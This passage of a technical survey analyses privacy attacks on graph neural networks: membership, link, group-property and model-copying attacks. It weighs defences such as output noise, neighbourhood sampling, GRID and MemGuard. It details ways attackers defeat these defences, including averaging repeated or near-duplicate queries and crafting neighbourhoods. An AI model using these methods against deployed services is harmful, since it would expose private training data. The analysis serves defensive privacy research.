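for every node and every possible output. The leakage parameter $\varepsilon_R$ is the logarithm of the highest odds that an attacker could ever reach, so lower is better.

If the operator trains on a random quarter of the nodes, the prior odds that a node is a member are 1 to 3. An output that is 30 times as likely for a member as for a non-member raises those odds to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so an $\varepsilon_R$ of 2.3 means that an attacker can be at most 91% certain that a node is a member. The limit is 83% at an $\varepsilon_R$ of 1.6 and 99.95% at 7.7.

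Including the prior changes the estimates. Yıldırım and Khosla also estimate a version without it, which limits only how much more likely an output is for a member than for a non-member. When a quarter of the nodes are sampled at random, the two versions should differ by the logarithm of 3, about 1.1. For an undefended GCN on Cora, the estimate is 3.5 with the prior and 2.3 without it. With snowball sampling, the estimates are about 11 and 4.8. The nodes with the most revealing outputs tend to be ones that snowball sampling rarely picks, so even strong evidence leaves the attacker with some doubt.

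A prior can also put a lower bound on $\varepsilon_R$. If the sampling method includes some node 90% of the time, the odds that it was included are already 9 to 1 before the attacker sees anything, so $\varepsilon_R$ is at least 2.2 even if the model outputs pure noise.

### A thousand models, with noise and without edges

To estimate the parameter, Yıldırım and Khosla drew 1,000 training graphs from Cora or CiteSeer and trained a model on each. Every model then took a turn as the target, with the others as shadow models. For a given node, the attack

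1. divides the shadow models into those that trained on the node and those that did not;
2. records how strongly each favours the node's correct class, measured as the logarithm of that class's odds;
3. fits a normal distribution to each of the two groups;
4. calls the node a member if the target's value is more likely under the first distribution.

This is the weak test. The strong test multiplies the ratio in the last step by the prior odds. Even in the weak test, the attacker knows the whole graph, all the features, the correct labels and the sampling method. A statistical model then converts the counts of wrong verdicts for each node into a range of plausible values for $\varepsilon_R$.

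The experiments include two changes that resemble the defences. One adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. Yıldırım and Khosla call the result "noisy" output, but according to the appendix the noise is added to the parameters of the last layer, not to the answers. The other removes all edges when the model computes an answer. Because the models take turns as the target, the shadow models presumably undergo the same change as the target, although the paper does not state this outright. If so, the attacker has fully adjusted to the defence, unlike the attacker assumed in 2021.

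The table gives median estimates of $\varepsilon_R$ for random sampling and the weak test.

| Graph, share of nodes in training | Model | Unchanged | Noise | No edges | Noise and no edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 25% | GCN | 2.3 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Cora, 25% | GAT | 7.4 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Cora, 50% | GCN | 4.4 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| Cora, 50% | GAT | 2.5 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| CiteSeer, 25% | GCN | 7.5 | 3.2 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
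| CiteSeer, 25% | GAT | 7.3 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| CiteSeer, 50% | GCN | 8.6 | 4.6 | 9.9 | 6.3 |
| CiteSeer, 50% | GAT | 8.0 | 3.8 | 9.0 | 4.9 |

Adding noise lowers the leakage estimate in every row, while removing the edges raises it in all but one. For a GCN on either split of Cora, combining the two defences leaves more leakage than using neither.

The exception is GAT with a quarter of Cora in training, where removing the edges lowers the median from 7.4 to 1.9. The strong test gives a similar fall, from 8.3 to 3.5. Yıldırım and Khosla point out the contrast between architectures but do not explain it. Oddly, the same architecture on the same graph behaves in the opposite way when half the nodes are in training. If the two edge settings in the quarter-training row were swapped, it would look like all the others. That may be a coincidence, but one row is too little evidence for an operator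 to choose edge removal for a GAT.

The larger estimates are also imprecise. With a quarter of the nodes in training, a given node is a non-member in about 750 of the 1,000 models. Even if the attack never wrongly classifies it as a member in those models, the true false positive rate could be as high as 0.4%. For an attack that identifies the node whenever it is a member, these counts can therefore support odds of up to about 83 to 1, an $\varepsilon_R$ of 4.4. Any higher estimate depends on the statistical model, which pools the results for many nodes. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the estimate are 2.2 and 2.4 for the unchanged GCN on the smaller Cora split, and 6.2 and 10 for the same GCN without edges. The increase on Cora is therefore well established, but on CiteSeer the ranges with and without edges overlap heavily, so the evidence there shows only that removing edges did not help.

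### Why edge removal does worse here than in 2021

The simplest explanation for the increase on Cora is isolated training nodes, as in Khosla's experiments. When the operator samples a quarter of the nodes at random, a member with two neighbours has a 56% chance of having neither in the training graph, and a member with four has a 32% chance of having none. Since $\varepsilon_R$ must hold for every node, a minority of isolated members is enough to raise it, even if an average such as AUROC falls.

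Snowball sampling yields better-connected training graphs, and edge removal performs better on them. Under the weak test, the median fell in five of eight cases. With half of Cora in training, it fell from 8.5 to 6.6 for GAT and from 8.6 to 8.3 for GCN, but with a quarter in training, it rose from 4.8 to 7.4 for GCN.

Across both tests and both sampling methods, removing the edges without adding noise lowered the median in 12 of 32 comparisons, raised it in 19 and left it the same in one. Adding noise lowered the median in 62 of 64 comparisons, left it the same in one and raised it in one. The increase was for GAT with random samples of half of Cora, where the median in the strong test rose from 2.4 to 2.9.

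The choice of test affects the level of the estimates more than the direction of the difference between them. For the undefended GCN on the smaller Cora split, the median is 2.3 with the weak test and 5.4 with the strong one, for the same models and answers. With noise, the medians are 1.6 and 3.2. The parameter describes the training method, not the attack, so a weaker attack can only underestimate it. The 2.3 and 1.6 are therefore best read as low estimates.

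This reverses the 2021 ranking, in which neighbourhood sampling beat noise on both Cora and Reddit. The two studies differ in several ways, including the attack, the measure and the type of noise, but the most important difference is probably the attacker's preparation. An attacker who has trained on posteriors computed without neighbours can learn to interpret them, whereas noise destroys some of the information and leaves even a well-prepared attacker with less.

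Yıldırım and Khosla's 2026 results cover leakage but not accuracy, so their noise may have caused some label loss, which the earlier comparison did not allow. In Khosla's figures, edge removal lowers accuracy on Cora by 14 to 19 percentage points with half the nodes in training, which gives some idea of the accuracy lost to this defence.

### Gaussian noise against neighbourhood sampling

No published experiment appears to compare Gaussian noise on a GNN's answers with NSD using the same models, attack and measure of utility loss. The study by Yıldırım and Khosla comes closest, but it differs from such a comparison for both defences.

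Noise on the last layer's parameters differs from noise on the posteriors in two ways. If $h$ is the vector that the last layer multiplies by its weights, independent noise of standard deviation 0.25 on each weight gives each logit noise of standard deviation $0.25\lVert h \rVert$. Nodes with longer vectors, which often have more confident posteriors, therefore receive more noise. If the operator draws the noise once and keeps it, repeated queries return the same posterior, so a user cannot average the noise away. An operator who adds fresh noise to each posterior has neither advantage, and cannot assume the same improvement from 2.3 to 1.6.

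However, removing all edges ($k = 0$) is the most extreme form of neighbourhood sampling. At $k = 2$ or 3, most Cora nodes would keep more than half of their neighbours, chosen at random for each query. Neither the harm nor the benefit of $k = 0$ necessarily applies at these settings, and nobody has measured NSD there against an attacker who trained on its outputs.

The 2021 Laplace results roughly indicate how Gaussian noise would have performed in the same comparison. Gaussian noise has lighter tails, so an operator can add slightly more of it before labels begin to change. For two classes with a gap of 0.6, keeping label changes to 1% allows a standard deviation of 0.18 with Gaussian noise and 0.16 with Laplace noise. Keeping them to 0.1% allows 0.14 and 0.11, respectively. Plain Gaussian noise should therefore have done somewhat better than plain Laplace noise at a label loss near zero,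 but such a small difference could hardly have closed the gap between 0.830 and 0.500 on Reddit.

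## Output noise against link, property and model-copying attacks

A membership attack uses one posterior at a time, a link attack compares two, and an attack on a group property or on the model itself can use hundreds or thousands. If each posterior has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in the average of $n$ posteriors has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Noise that protects a single posterior may therefore do little to hide what many posteriors have in common.

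### Similar posteriors suggest an edge

Linked nodes aggregate each other's features, so a GNN tends to give them similar posteriors. A common measure of this similarity is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. *GRID* (Lou, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cosine similarity on Cora of 0.94 for linked nodes and 0.63 for unlinked ones. The simplest link attack ranks pairs of nodes by similarity and needs no training.

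Independent noise weakens this signal but doesn't remove it. Suppose there are seven classes and every posterior has a top probability of 0.77, with the rest shared equally. At the Cora similarities, the dot product averages 0.57 for linked pairs and 0.38 for unlinked ones. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 leaves both averages unchanged but scatters individual values around them with a standard deviation of 0.24. If every pair had exactly the average dot product for its group before noise was added, the noise would reduce the AUROC of an attack that ranks pairs by dot product from 1 to about 0.71. It would also change up to 3% of labels at this level of confidence, and more where confidence is lower.

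*GraphTheft* tested Laplace noise against link inference at scales from 0.5 to 8. Without noise, an attacker with access to node embeddings (the internal vectors from which a model computes its posteriors) could reach an AUROC of about 0.98 on Cora. Noise on the embeddings lowered the attack's accuracy noticeably between scales 0.5 and 1, and scales of 2 or more gave strong protection. The study concludes that noise on posteriors alone is insufficient. The models' own accuracy also fell as the noise grew, most sharply on Cora. This loss is unsurprising, since Laplace noise of scale 2 on posteriors changes the label in 38% of queries even when a two-class model assigns probability 1 to one class.

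### GRID: computed noise that keeps every label

Lou and colleagues compute the noise instead of drawing it at random. Their method, Graph Link Disguise (GRID), aims to make linked nodes look like nodes three edges apart. They decided against making linked nodes as dissimilar as possible, because an attacker who knew about the defence could then search for unusually dissimilar pairs.

Let $\mathcal{P}_i$ be the direct neighbours of node $i$ and $\mathcal{Q}_i$ the nodes $n$ hops away, with $n = 3$ in the main experiments. GRID looks for the noise vector $s_i$ that minimises

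$$D_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{P}_i} \mathrm{sim}(y_i + s_i, y_j) - \sum_{k \in \mathcal{Q}_i} \mathrm{sim}(y_i + s_i, y_k),$$

where sim is the cosine similarity plus the Pearson correlation. The noise must satisfy three constraints:

- the largest entry of the posterior stays the largest;
- all entries stay between 0 and 1 and sum to one;
- the absolute changes to the entries add up to at most a distortion budget θ.

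The formula does not quite match the stated aim because it has no floor at zero. Only the constraints prevent the optimisation from making linked nodes less similar than 3-hop pairs.

GRID adds noise only to a set of core nodes, chosen so that every edge with a revealing similarity has at least one end in the set. Edges that already look like 3-hop pairs need no protection. The operator goes through the edges from most to least similar and, if neither end is in the set yet, adds the end with the higher total similarity to its neighbours. Noise computed separately for both ends of an edge can partly cancel, so adding noise to fewer nodes also protects better. On PubMed, with 3,201 core nodes out of 19,717, the simplest attack was right for 61% of pairs, compared with 68% when every node received noise. The computation took under two hours instead of more than twelve.

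The table gives attack AUROCs for a GCN at θ = 0.4. The first attack uses only similarity, the second trains on a shadow graph, and the third has access to the node features and part of the real graph. AIDS and ENZYMES are chemical datasets.

| Graph | Similarity only, before → after | Shadow graph, before → after | Features and partial graph, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.93 → 0.69 | 0.94 → 0.73 | 0.96 → 0.70 |
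| CiteSeer | 0.94 → 0.69 | 0.97 → 0.73 | 0.98 → 0.71 |
| PubMed | 0.87 → 0.68 | 0.89 → 0.71 | 0.97 → 0.71 |
| AIDS | 0.70 → 0.59 | 0.73 → 0.59 | 0.98 → 0.74 |
| ENZYMES | 0.63 → 0.56 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.89 → 0.68 |

The label constraint keeps the model's accuracy unchanged, but the probabilities can change considerably. With a budget of 0.4, GRID can turn 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 into 0.51, 0.39 and 0.10. The attacks' recall fell to about 50% only when the budget θ approached 1.0. At that budget, GRID could flatten the same probabilities to almost a third each, and the user would learn little beyond the label.

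Lou and colleagues also compared GRID with five other defences, including MemGuard and GAP. GRID needed an average distortion of 0.147 per node to push the recall of the shadow-graph attack on CiteSeer below 70%, while the best competitor needed 0.359. Most of GRID's advantage comes from choosing which posteriors to change. It altered the posteriors of only 1,569 of the 3,323 nodes, so the average change to an altered posterior was about 0.31.

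An attacker who knows how GRID works can partly overcome it. Lou and colleagues tested an attacker who knows that $n = 3$ and trains the strongest attack to treat 3-hop pairs as linked. On Cora, recall rose from 69% to 76% and precision fell from 70% to 60%. The AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.79, so knowing the defence helped the attacker, although Lou and colleagues present the trade-off between recall and precision as evidence of robustness. GRID guarantees that labels stay the same, but the evidence for its privacy comes from tests like these.

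### Changing one node and watching another

Influence attacks infer edges from how one node's features affect another's posterior, rather than from similarity. Wu, Long and colleagues developed one such attack, LinkTeller, for services where users supply features and the operator holds the edges. The attacker queries a set of nodes, changes the features of node $v$ and queries again. If the posterior of node $u$ changes, $v$ probably lies in its neighbourhood, and a large change suggests a direct edge. Without noise, the posterior of a node outside $v$'s reach does not change, so even tiny changes are informative.

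In the averaging model from the neighbourhood example, the first class has a probability of 0.88, and switching one of the eight neighbours from +1 to −1 lowers it to 0.82. This change of 0.06 is the attacker's signal. If each answer has fresh Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2, the difference between two answers has noise with a standard deviation of 0.28, which easily hides the signal. An attacker can respond by making larger changes to the features or sending more queries.

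Storing one noise draw per node prevents users from averaging repeated answers, but it doesn't protect against an influence attack. An attacker who changes a feature and queries again can subtract the first answer from the second. This cancels the stored noise exactly and leaves the true change, unless clipping interferes. To prevent this, the operator would have to draw new noise whenever any feature in the query changes.

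Neighbourhood sampling has a similar weakness. With $k = 2$ and eight neighbours, $v$ is sampled for only a quarter of the answers for $u$, but when it is, it has four times its usual weight in the mean, so its average influence on the aggregated features is unchanged. A single pair of queries becomes unreliable because the choice of neighbours alone changes the posterior, but many pairs can still reveal the edge. For a node with $k$ or fewer neighbours, the defence changes nothing and one pair is enough.

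Lou and colleagues adapted GRID to this type of attack by recomputing the noise for the queried nodes at each query. They tested it on a GAT against LinkTeller and Link-Infiltrator. In Link-Infiltrator, the attacker attaches one new node to $u$ and another to $v$, then checks whether the second new node changes the posterior of the first.

| Attack on Cora | Precision, before → after | Recall, before → after |
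|---|---|---|
| LinkTeller | 83% → 58% | 85% → 75% |
| Link-Infiltrator | 92% → 64% | 94% → 83% |

The attacks still found most of the edges, but with many more false positives. Lou and colleagues explain that the recomputed noise changes posteriors even where no edge exists, so the attacker mistakes noise for influence. The paper also reports AUROCs for LinkTeller under GRID, but they are identical to those it reports for a different attack, so precision and recall are safer to rely on.

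### Group properties

Wang and Wang's *Group Property Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2022) studies attackers who want to learn a property of the whole training graph, such as whether it contains more men than women, or more links within genders than between them. The attacker samples many smaller graphs with and without the property, collects the posteriors a model gives for each, and trains a classifier on them to tell the two groups apart. With 20% of the training graph and black-box access, the attack was right 90% to 100% of the time for properties of nodes and 72% to 92% for properties of links.

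This works even if the model does not take gender as an input. On the social network Pokec, gender has a correlation of 0.81 with height, which the model does use. Wang and Wang also found that different groups influence a model to different degrees, so changing the mix of groups in the training data shifts the distribution of posteriors.

Wang and Wang tested Laplace noise with scales from 0.1 to 10 and found that enough of it brought the attack's accuracy to around 50%. This took a scale of about 0.5 when they added the noise to a GCN's first-layer embeddings and about 5 when they added it to the second layer. With noise of scale 1 on the first layer, the Pokec model classified 60% of nodes correctly in a two-class task. They call this acceptable because it beats guessing, but that is a weak standard. The loss of accuracy stayed below 10% on Facebook with noise on the second layer, but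 reached 50.7% on PubMed.

In most settings below scale 5, adding noise to the posteriors weakened the black-box attack less than adding noise to the gradients during training. At scale 5, Laplace noise changes the label in 45% of queries even when a two-class model is completely certain, so a defence that needs this much noise leaves the user with almost no useful information.

Even the successful results may overstate the protection. The attack on posteriors joined them into one long vector or took differences between them, and neither operation averages out noise. Averaging 700 posteriors would reduce the standard deviation of Laplace noise of scale 1 from 1.41 to 0.05. An attacker could compute these averages from the same posteriors, though whether they alone reveal the property depends on the graph.

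Wang and Wang also tried releasing only the top few probabilities or only the label, but rejected both because each either left the attack strong or made the model too inaccurate. Releasing only the label does not change the predicted class, so it must have failed to stop the attack. This suggests that the predicted classes reveal much about the mix of groups, and noise that preserves every label would not remove that information.

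Graph reconstruction usually starts from a different output, an embedding that summarises the whole graph in one vector. The attacker trains a decoder to turn these vectors into graphs with a structure similar to the originals. Laplace noise on the vector weakens the attack, but the attacker has only one vector per graph and so cannot average over nodes. This result therefore gives little reason to expect noise to work when a service releases thousands of node posteriors. *GraphTheft* covers only links and the attributes of single nodes, so it does not show whether noise on posteriors would hinder graph reconstruction.

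### Copying the model

An attacker who wants to copy a model has even more to average. In the attack by Shen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, the attacker

1. queries the target with a graph of nodes from the same source as its training data;
2. collects a response for each node, which may be a posterior, an embedding or a position on a two-dimensional map made for display;
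3. trains a GNN to reproduce those responses from the nodes' features and edges;
4. freezes that GNN and trains a small classifier on top of it, using the true labels of the queried nodes.

On PubMed, the target model classified 92.4% of nodes correctly. A copy built from its posteriors classified 87.5% correctly, compared with 82.3% for a copy built only from map positions.

Noise hardly changes what step 3 converges to. Let $r_i$ be the true response for node $i$, $f(x_i)$ the copy's output and $\eta_i$ independent Gaussian noise on each of $C$ entries. For any fixed copy, the expected squared error is

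$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x_i) - (r_i + \eta_i)\rVert^2 = \lVert f(x_i) - r_i\rVert^2 + C\sigma^2.$$

The noise adds the same amount to every candidate copy's expected error, so the copy that best fits the true responses also has the lowest expected error on the noisy ones. A copy trained on few queries will fit some of the noise, but one trained on many cannot fit each random error, because it must give similar nodes similar outputs. If the copy treats 100 queried nodes alike, noise with σ = 0.2 averages out to a standard deviation of 0.02 in the value it learns for them. A limit on repeated queries would not help, because the attacker does not have to repeat any. Clipping and renormalising the answers would bias the copy's probabilities, but the most probable class would often stay the same.

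An experiment by Shen and colleagues is consistent with this. They added Gaussian noise to embeddings and map positions for ACM, a graph of 3,025 research papers, and trained GraphSAGE copies. With map positions, the copy's accuracy began to fall only when σ exceeded 7. With embeddings, it changed little even as the noise grew. They concluded that their preliminary test gave no concrete evidence that random noise would counter the attack. The σ of 7 for map positions does not show how much noise a posterior could tolerate, because positions on such maps commonly span tens of units.

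The copies may also have stayed accurate because the attacker already has features, edges and true labels for the queried nodes, which are enough to train a decent classifier without querying the target. On PubMed, an earlier attack that never queries the target produced a model with 79.9% accuracy. A copy could therefore be accurate under heavy noise even if the attacker learned little from the target's responses. Fidelity, the share of nodes on which the copy and target agree, would be a better test if the experiment also included a model trained without queries.

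Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, give two more reasons to doubt the original accuracy figures. First, they found that the published code of Shen and colleagues drew test nodes from the whole dataset, including nodes used to train the target or the copy. If the noise experiment used the same code, its scores are probably too high at every noise level. Second, with separate test nodes, one of Podhajski and colleagues' own copies classified 85.9% of PubMed nodes correctly, compared with 84.4% for its target, so some of the copy's accuracy must have come from the attacker's labels.

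Their attack also gets more from each response. It trains the copy to match the target's response for the same node while keeping the responses for different nodes apart, and it trains on altered versions of the graph with some edges dropped and some features masked. On CiteSeer, it matched the earlier attack with half the queries when the responses were posteriors or embeddings. Podhajski and colleagues again tested noise by adding Gaussian noise to embeddings and map positions, so the evidence here remains weakest on how noisy posteriors affect copying.

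### Where noise is affordable

The noise an operator needs depends on how many answers the attacker can combine. Suppose σ = 0.2 is enough to protect a secret that affects one answer. The table gives the σ that leaves the same noise after the attacker averages their answers, and the share of labels that σ would change for a two-class model that gives one class a probability of 1.

| Answers the attacker can average | σ needed | Labels changed |
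|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 13% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 36% |
| 700 | 5.3 | 45% |

A link attack based on similarity compares two posteriors per pair, so it belongs near the top of the table, where noise reduces accuracy only slightly. GRID reduces label accuracy even less, but an attacker who already suspects a particular link can still do better than guessing. Influence attacks start near the top and move down as the attacker adds queries. Group property inference and model copying combine hundreds of answers from the start. Independent noise on posteriors is a poor defence against those two attacks, because it would make individual answers useless to honest users before it hid the pattern across them.

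## Repeated queries and attacker-chosen neighbourhoods

Output perturbation depends on drawing fresh noise for every query, and NSD on drawing fresh neighbours. An attacker can collect many draws by repeating a query, or can supply a neighbourhood that leaves NSD nothing to discard. Nobody seems to have measured an averaging attack on a GNN's noisy posteriors or on NSD, so the figures for graphs here are calculated. The measured attacks are on image classifiers and statistical databases.

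### Averaging fresh noise

Averaging $T$ independent answers to the same query reduces the noise from σ to $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, so for the attacker who looks only at confidence, the AUROC becomes

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(T) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2(s^2 + \sigma^2/T)}}\right).$$

The table continues the earlier example, with average confidences of 0.90 and 0.80 and σ = 0.2.

| Queries per node | Noise left after averaging | AUROC |
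|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.725 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.756 |
| No defence | 0 | 0.760 |

Adding more noise only delays the attacker. Noise with σ = 2.8 lowers the AUROC to 0.51 for a single query, but about 8,000 queries bring it back to 0.75. That much noise also makes a single answer nearly meaningless to an honest user.

Clipping biases the average of repeated queries. Setting negative results to zero removes errors on one side only, so with σ = 0.2 a class with a true probability of 0 averages 0.08. With two classes, after clipping and renormalising, a true confidence of 0.90 averages about 0.88, while 0.80 stays at about 0.80. More queries do not correct this bias, but the bias hardly protects members because it leaves the order of the nodes intact, and AUROC depends only on that order. An attacker who knows σ can also calculate and reverse the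 bias.

*Output Randomization* (2021) measured the effect of averaging in a different kind of attack, a search for small changes to an image that make a classifier err. The attacker could see inside the model and overcame the defence by averaging 10, 50 or 100 noisy samples. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) found averaging impractical for attackers who see only the outputs, because it took a huge number of queries. They probably need so many because the signal is small. They must detect how a tiny change to the image moves the output. If the output moves by 0.001 and σ = 0.2, they need 80,000 queries on each version of the image to make the noise as small as the signal. A membership attacker looks for a difference of about 0.1, and four queries are enough to reduce the noise to that size.

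A limit on the total number of queries does little to stop a membership attacker either. *CREDIT* (2026) reports that repeated queries make a copied model worse, since each repeat uses up a query that could have covered a new input. But a membership attacker may be interested in only one node, and can then use many of its queries on that node.

Repeated queries are even more damaging to binned Laplace noise. If two classes share a bin, the noise preserves the true difference between their probabilities; otherwise, the difference is random and almost never repeats. The attacker can therefore repeat the query and look for a difference that recurs. With seven classes in two bins, a given pair shares a bin in 43% of answers, so the true difference has a 97% chance of appearing at least twice in ten queries. Because the probabilities sum to one, the attacker can then use the differences to calculate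 the whole posterior exactly, at any noise scale. Clipping would hinder this attack, as it would the single-answer version.

### Returning the same noise

The operator can defend against repeated queries by adding the same noise each time a query is repeated. It can store every draw, or generate the noise from the query and a secret key, which avoids storing the draws. In the example, the AUROC then stays at 0.62 however often the attacker repeats the query. The key has to be secret because an attacker who knew it could compute the Gaussian noise and subtract it. It also has to be the same for all users, or an attacker with ten accounts would get ten independent draws.

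If the noise is fixed, a node whose predicted class it flips will get the wrong class on every query. In a two-class model with σ = 0.2, this would happen to 36% of nodes whose two class scores differ by 0.1. *ADS-C* (2026), a defence against model copying, accepts such permanent errors and argues that they may be preferable to answers that change from one query to the next.

*MemGuard* especially needs fixed randomness because it has only two possible answers for each query. With probability $p$ it returns a computed perturbation of the posterior, and otherwise it returns the true posterior. An attacker who has seen both can calculate $p$ from the distance between them and compare it with how often each appeared to tell which is true, unless $p$ is close to one half. At $p = 0.5$, seeing both takes three queries on average, although *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which avoids a randomised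 design because of this attack, gives the figure as five. To prevent the attack, *MemGuard* rounds each feature of the query, hashes the result and uses the hash to make the random choice. The rounding is meant to give a slightly altered query the same choice.

Rounding does not help when features are already zeros and ones. On Cora, an attacker can flip any one of a node's 1,433 word indicators to get a new hash, and flipping two gives more than a million variants. Each variant gets new noise but has nearly the same true posterior, so the attacker can again average out the noise, with a small error from the altered words. Rahimian and colleagues inferred membership from 100 altered copies of each record, and on three datasets with binary features their attack worked best when each feature had only a 0.5% to 1.5% chance of being flipped.

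If users submit their own subgraphs, an attacker can change the query without changing the true answer by adding a node with no edges. The operator can remove such nodes before computing the hash. An extra edge at the border of the neighbourhood is harder to deal with, because it changes a GCN's posterior only slightly but changes the noise completely.

Attacks on databases show how well this can work. Diffix is a commercial system that answers counting queries with noise generated from a secret value and the conditions in the query. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on a reimplementation of Diffix that adds redundant conditions to queries, such as requiring an age of at least 15 when the query already requires an age of 23. The extra condition changes the noise but not the people counted. With a median of 304 queries per person,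 the attack correctly inferred a secret attribute for 87% to 97% of the people in four datasets.

An attacker can still average out the noise when a system always adds the same noise to counts of the same people, however the query is worded. The algorithm behind TableBuilder, the Australian statistics bureau's online census tool, works this way. Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, split the same population into two groups in many different ways, added the two noisy counts for each split and averaged the totals. Each group gets its own noise because its members differ, but the true total is always the same. Against noise between −2 and 2, the attack recovered 97% of the 107 counts in a synthetic dataset with 100 queries per count, and all of them with 400.

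A GNN operator might try to defend against near-duplicate queries by making the noise depend only on the node's identity and not on its features. However, an influence attack cancels such noise by subtraction. Diffix's designers faced the same dilemma, and *Diffix-Birch* (2018) describes their solution, which adds two kinds of noise. One depends only on the query's conditions and protects against averaging, while the other also depends on the people counted and protects against subtraction. But noise that depends on the data can reveal information about it, and Gadotti and colleagues exploited this too.

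This dilemma does not arise if the operator holds both the features and the graph and the user sends only a node's identifier. An attacker then cannot send near-duplicate queries or change the features, so keyed noise stops them from averaging repeated answers about one node.

### Query limits and privacy budgets

A limit on repeated queries has to be very strict, because the first few help the attacker most. Ten queries per node raise the AUROC to 0.725, and under a limit of ten per account, an attacker with ten accounts can make a hundred. The operator could count queries per node across all accounts, but an attacker could then use up a node's allowance and lock out honest users. Near-duplicate queries also get past any rule that counts only identical ones.

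Forough and Haddadi acknowledge that an attacker could average out DynaNoise's noise by sending repeated or similar queries. They assume that such queries are rare and did not test the attack. Their suggested remedies include storing answers, increasing the noise with the number of queries and monitoring for suspiciously similar queries. On a citation graph, monitoring would presumably cause many false alarms, since papers on the same subject share much of their vocabulary.

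The database attacks suggest that a query limit loose enough for ordinary use would still leave room for an attack. An optimised version of the attack on Diffix needed at most 32 queries per person. It targeted 55% of the people in the dataset and was right about 92% of them. Asghar and Kaafar doubt that monitoring can make up for a loose limit, because an attacker can mix the revealing queries with harmless ones, and detecting dangerous combinations is computationally intractable in general. When they reported their attack, the statistics bureau told them it planned to introduce per-user limits and monitor its logs.

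A privacy budget is a more reliable way to count queries. Every answer adds to the formal privacy loss, so rephrasing a query does not help the attacker, and the operator stops answering when the budget runs out. However, all accounts must share one budget, or an attacker could get more by opening new accounts.

Answers accurate enough to be useful use up far too much of the privacy budget. For each of five datasets, Rahimian and colleagues picked the largest logit noise that kept the model within 80% of its original accuracy. By their formula, a single answer then had an ε of roughly 500 to 10,000. For an attacker who queried every record in the evaluation, the total ε was between a million and a hundred million. The noise still protected well against the attacks they ran, but an operator with a meaningful privacy budget could not have released even one of those answers.

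### Repeated queries under NSD

Under NSD, an attacker who repeats a query sees the model's answers for many samples of neighbours. For the earlier node with eight neighbours and $k = 2$, the three possible answers (0.95, 0.73 and 0.27) average 0.83 over many queries, while the full neighbourhood gives 0.88. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) likewise points out that averaging a classifier's outputs over noisy inputs need not recover the clean output, because the network is nonlinear.

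In this example, however, the attacker can recover it by averaging the log-odds, which are 3, 1 and −1 for the three answers. Weighted by how often each occurs, they average exactly 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. The standard deviation is 1.13 for the log-odds from one query and 0.11 for the average over 100 queries. Recovery from a real GNN would be only approximate, because its hidden layers are nonlinear and a GCN's weights change when neighbours are missing.

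For nodes with few neighbours, repeated queries can reveal more than an undefended model would, since an undefended model returns the same posterior every time. If all the neighbours are different, each possible sample gives its own posterior. A node with four neighbours has four possible answers at $k = 3$, and an attacker needs about eight queries on average to see them all. Each answer leaves out a different neighbour, so together they show how much each one matters. If the graph is secret, the number of distinct answers also reveals the number of neighbours.

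With eight neighbours and $k = 2$, there are 28 possible answers, and it takes about 110 queries to see them all. With 492 neighbours and $k = 3$, there are nearly 20 million, so the attacker can only average the answers. For a member, one of the possible answers may come from exactly the neighbours it had in training. That answer is likely to reveal the most, but the attacker would still have to identify it.

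### Neighbourhoods the attacker chooses

If the user supplies the neighbourhood, as Olatunji and colleagues assume, an attacker does not need to repeat queries, because sending $k$ or fewer neighbours disables NSD.

He et al. tested an attack that meets this condition, though not against NSD. With 0-hop queries, in which the node's only edge is to itself, their attack on GraphSAGE was right for 79.1% of CiteSeer nodes. For any $k$ of 1 or more, NSD would not change the posteriors for these queries, so it would not reduce the attack's accuracy.

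NSD leaves the neighbourhoods of the neighbours it selects intact, so an attacker can still get information from more than $k$ neighbours. The attacker invents a node, makes it the queried node's only neighbour and attaches all the real neighbours to it. A two-layer model pools their features at the invented node in the first layer and passes the result to the queried node in the second. The posterior will differ from the one for the true graph, but the attacker can query the shadow model with graphs of the same shape and train the attack classifier on the outputs.

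An operator would find it hard to refuse such queries, because many real nodes also have few neighbours. A user's knowledge of the neighbourhood isn't suspicious either. In an example from Khosla, the network of a whole population may be public, while the list of people a researcher selected for a study is secret.

### When the operator holds the graph

NSD makes more sense when the user sends only an identifier and the operator looks up the neighbours. The attacker then cannot choose the neighbourhood, and the operator can fix one sample per node. One way is to compute a keyed hash of the node and each neighbour, in that order, and keep the $k$ neighbours with the lowest values. Every query for that node then returns the same posterior, whichever account sends it. This also limits what an attacker gains by waiting for the graph to change. When a node with $d$ neighbours gains another, its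 sample changes only with probability $k/(d+1)$, whereas redrawing the whole sample would give a new answer after every update.

As with fixed noise, a bad draw is permanent. Among nodes like the one in the example, 4% would always get a changed label.

A fixed sample can hide some edges when the user supplies the features and the operator holds the graph. An influence attack that changes node $w$ and watches node $v$ works only if $w$ is in the sample for $v$. The attacker can also change $v$ and watch $w$. If both nodes have eight neighbours, none of them shared, and $k = 2$, at least one of the two tests works for 44% of edges. With a fresh sample for every query, enough repeats would expose all of them. But a fixed sample adds no randomness to the tests that work, so each needs only one pair of queries. Answers for other nodes may expose some of the remaining edges, because NSD does not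 remove neighbours at the second hop.

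## Attackers that use only labels or train against the defence

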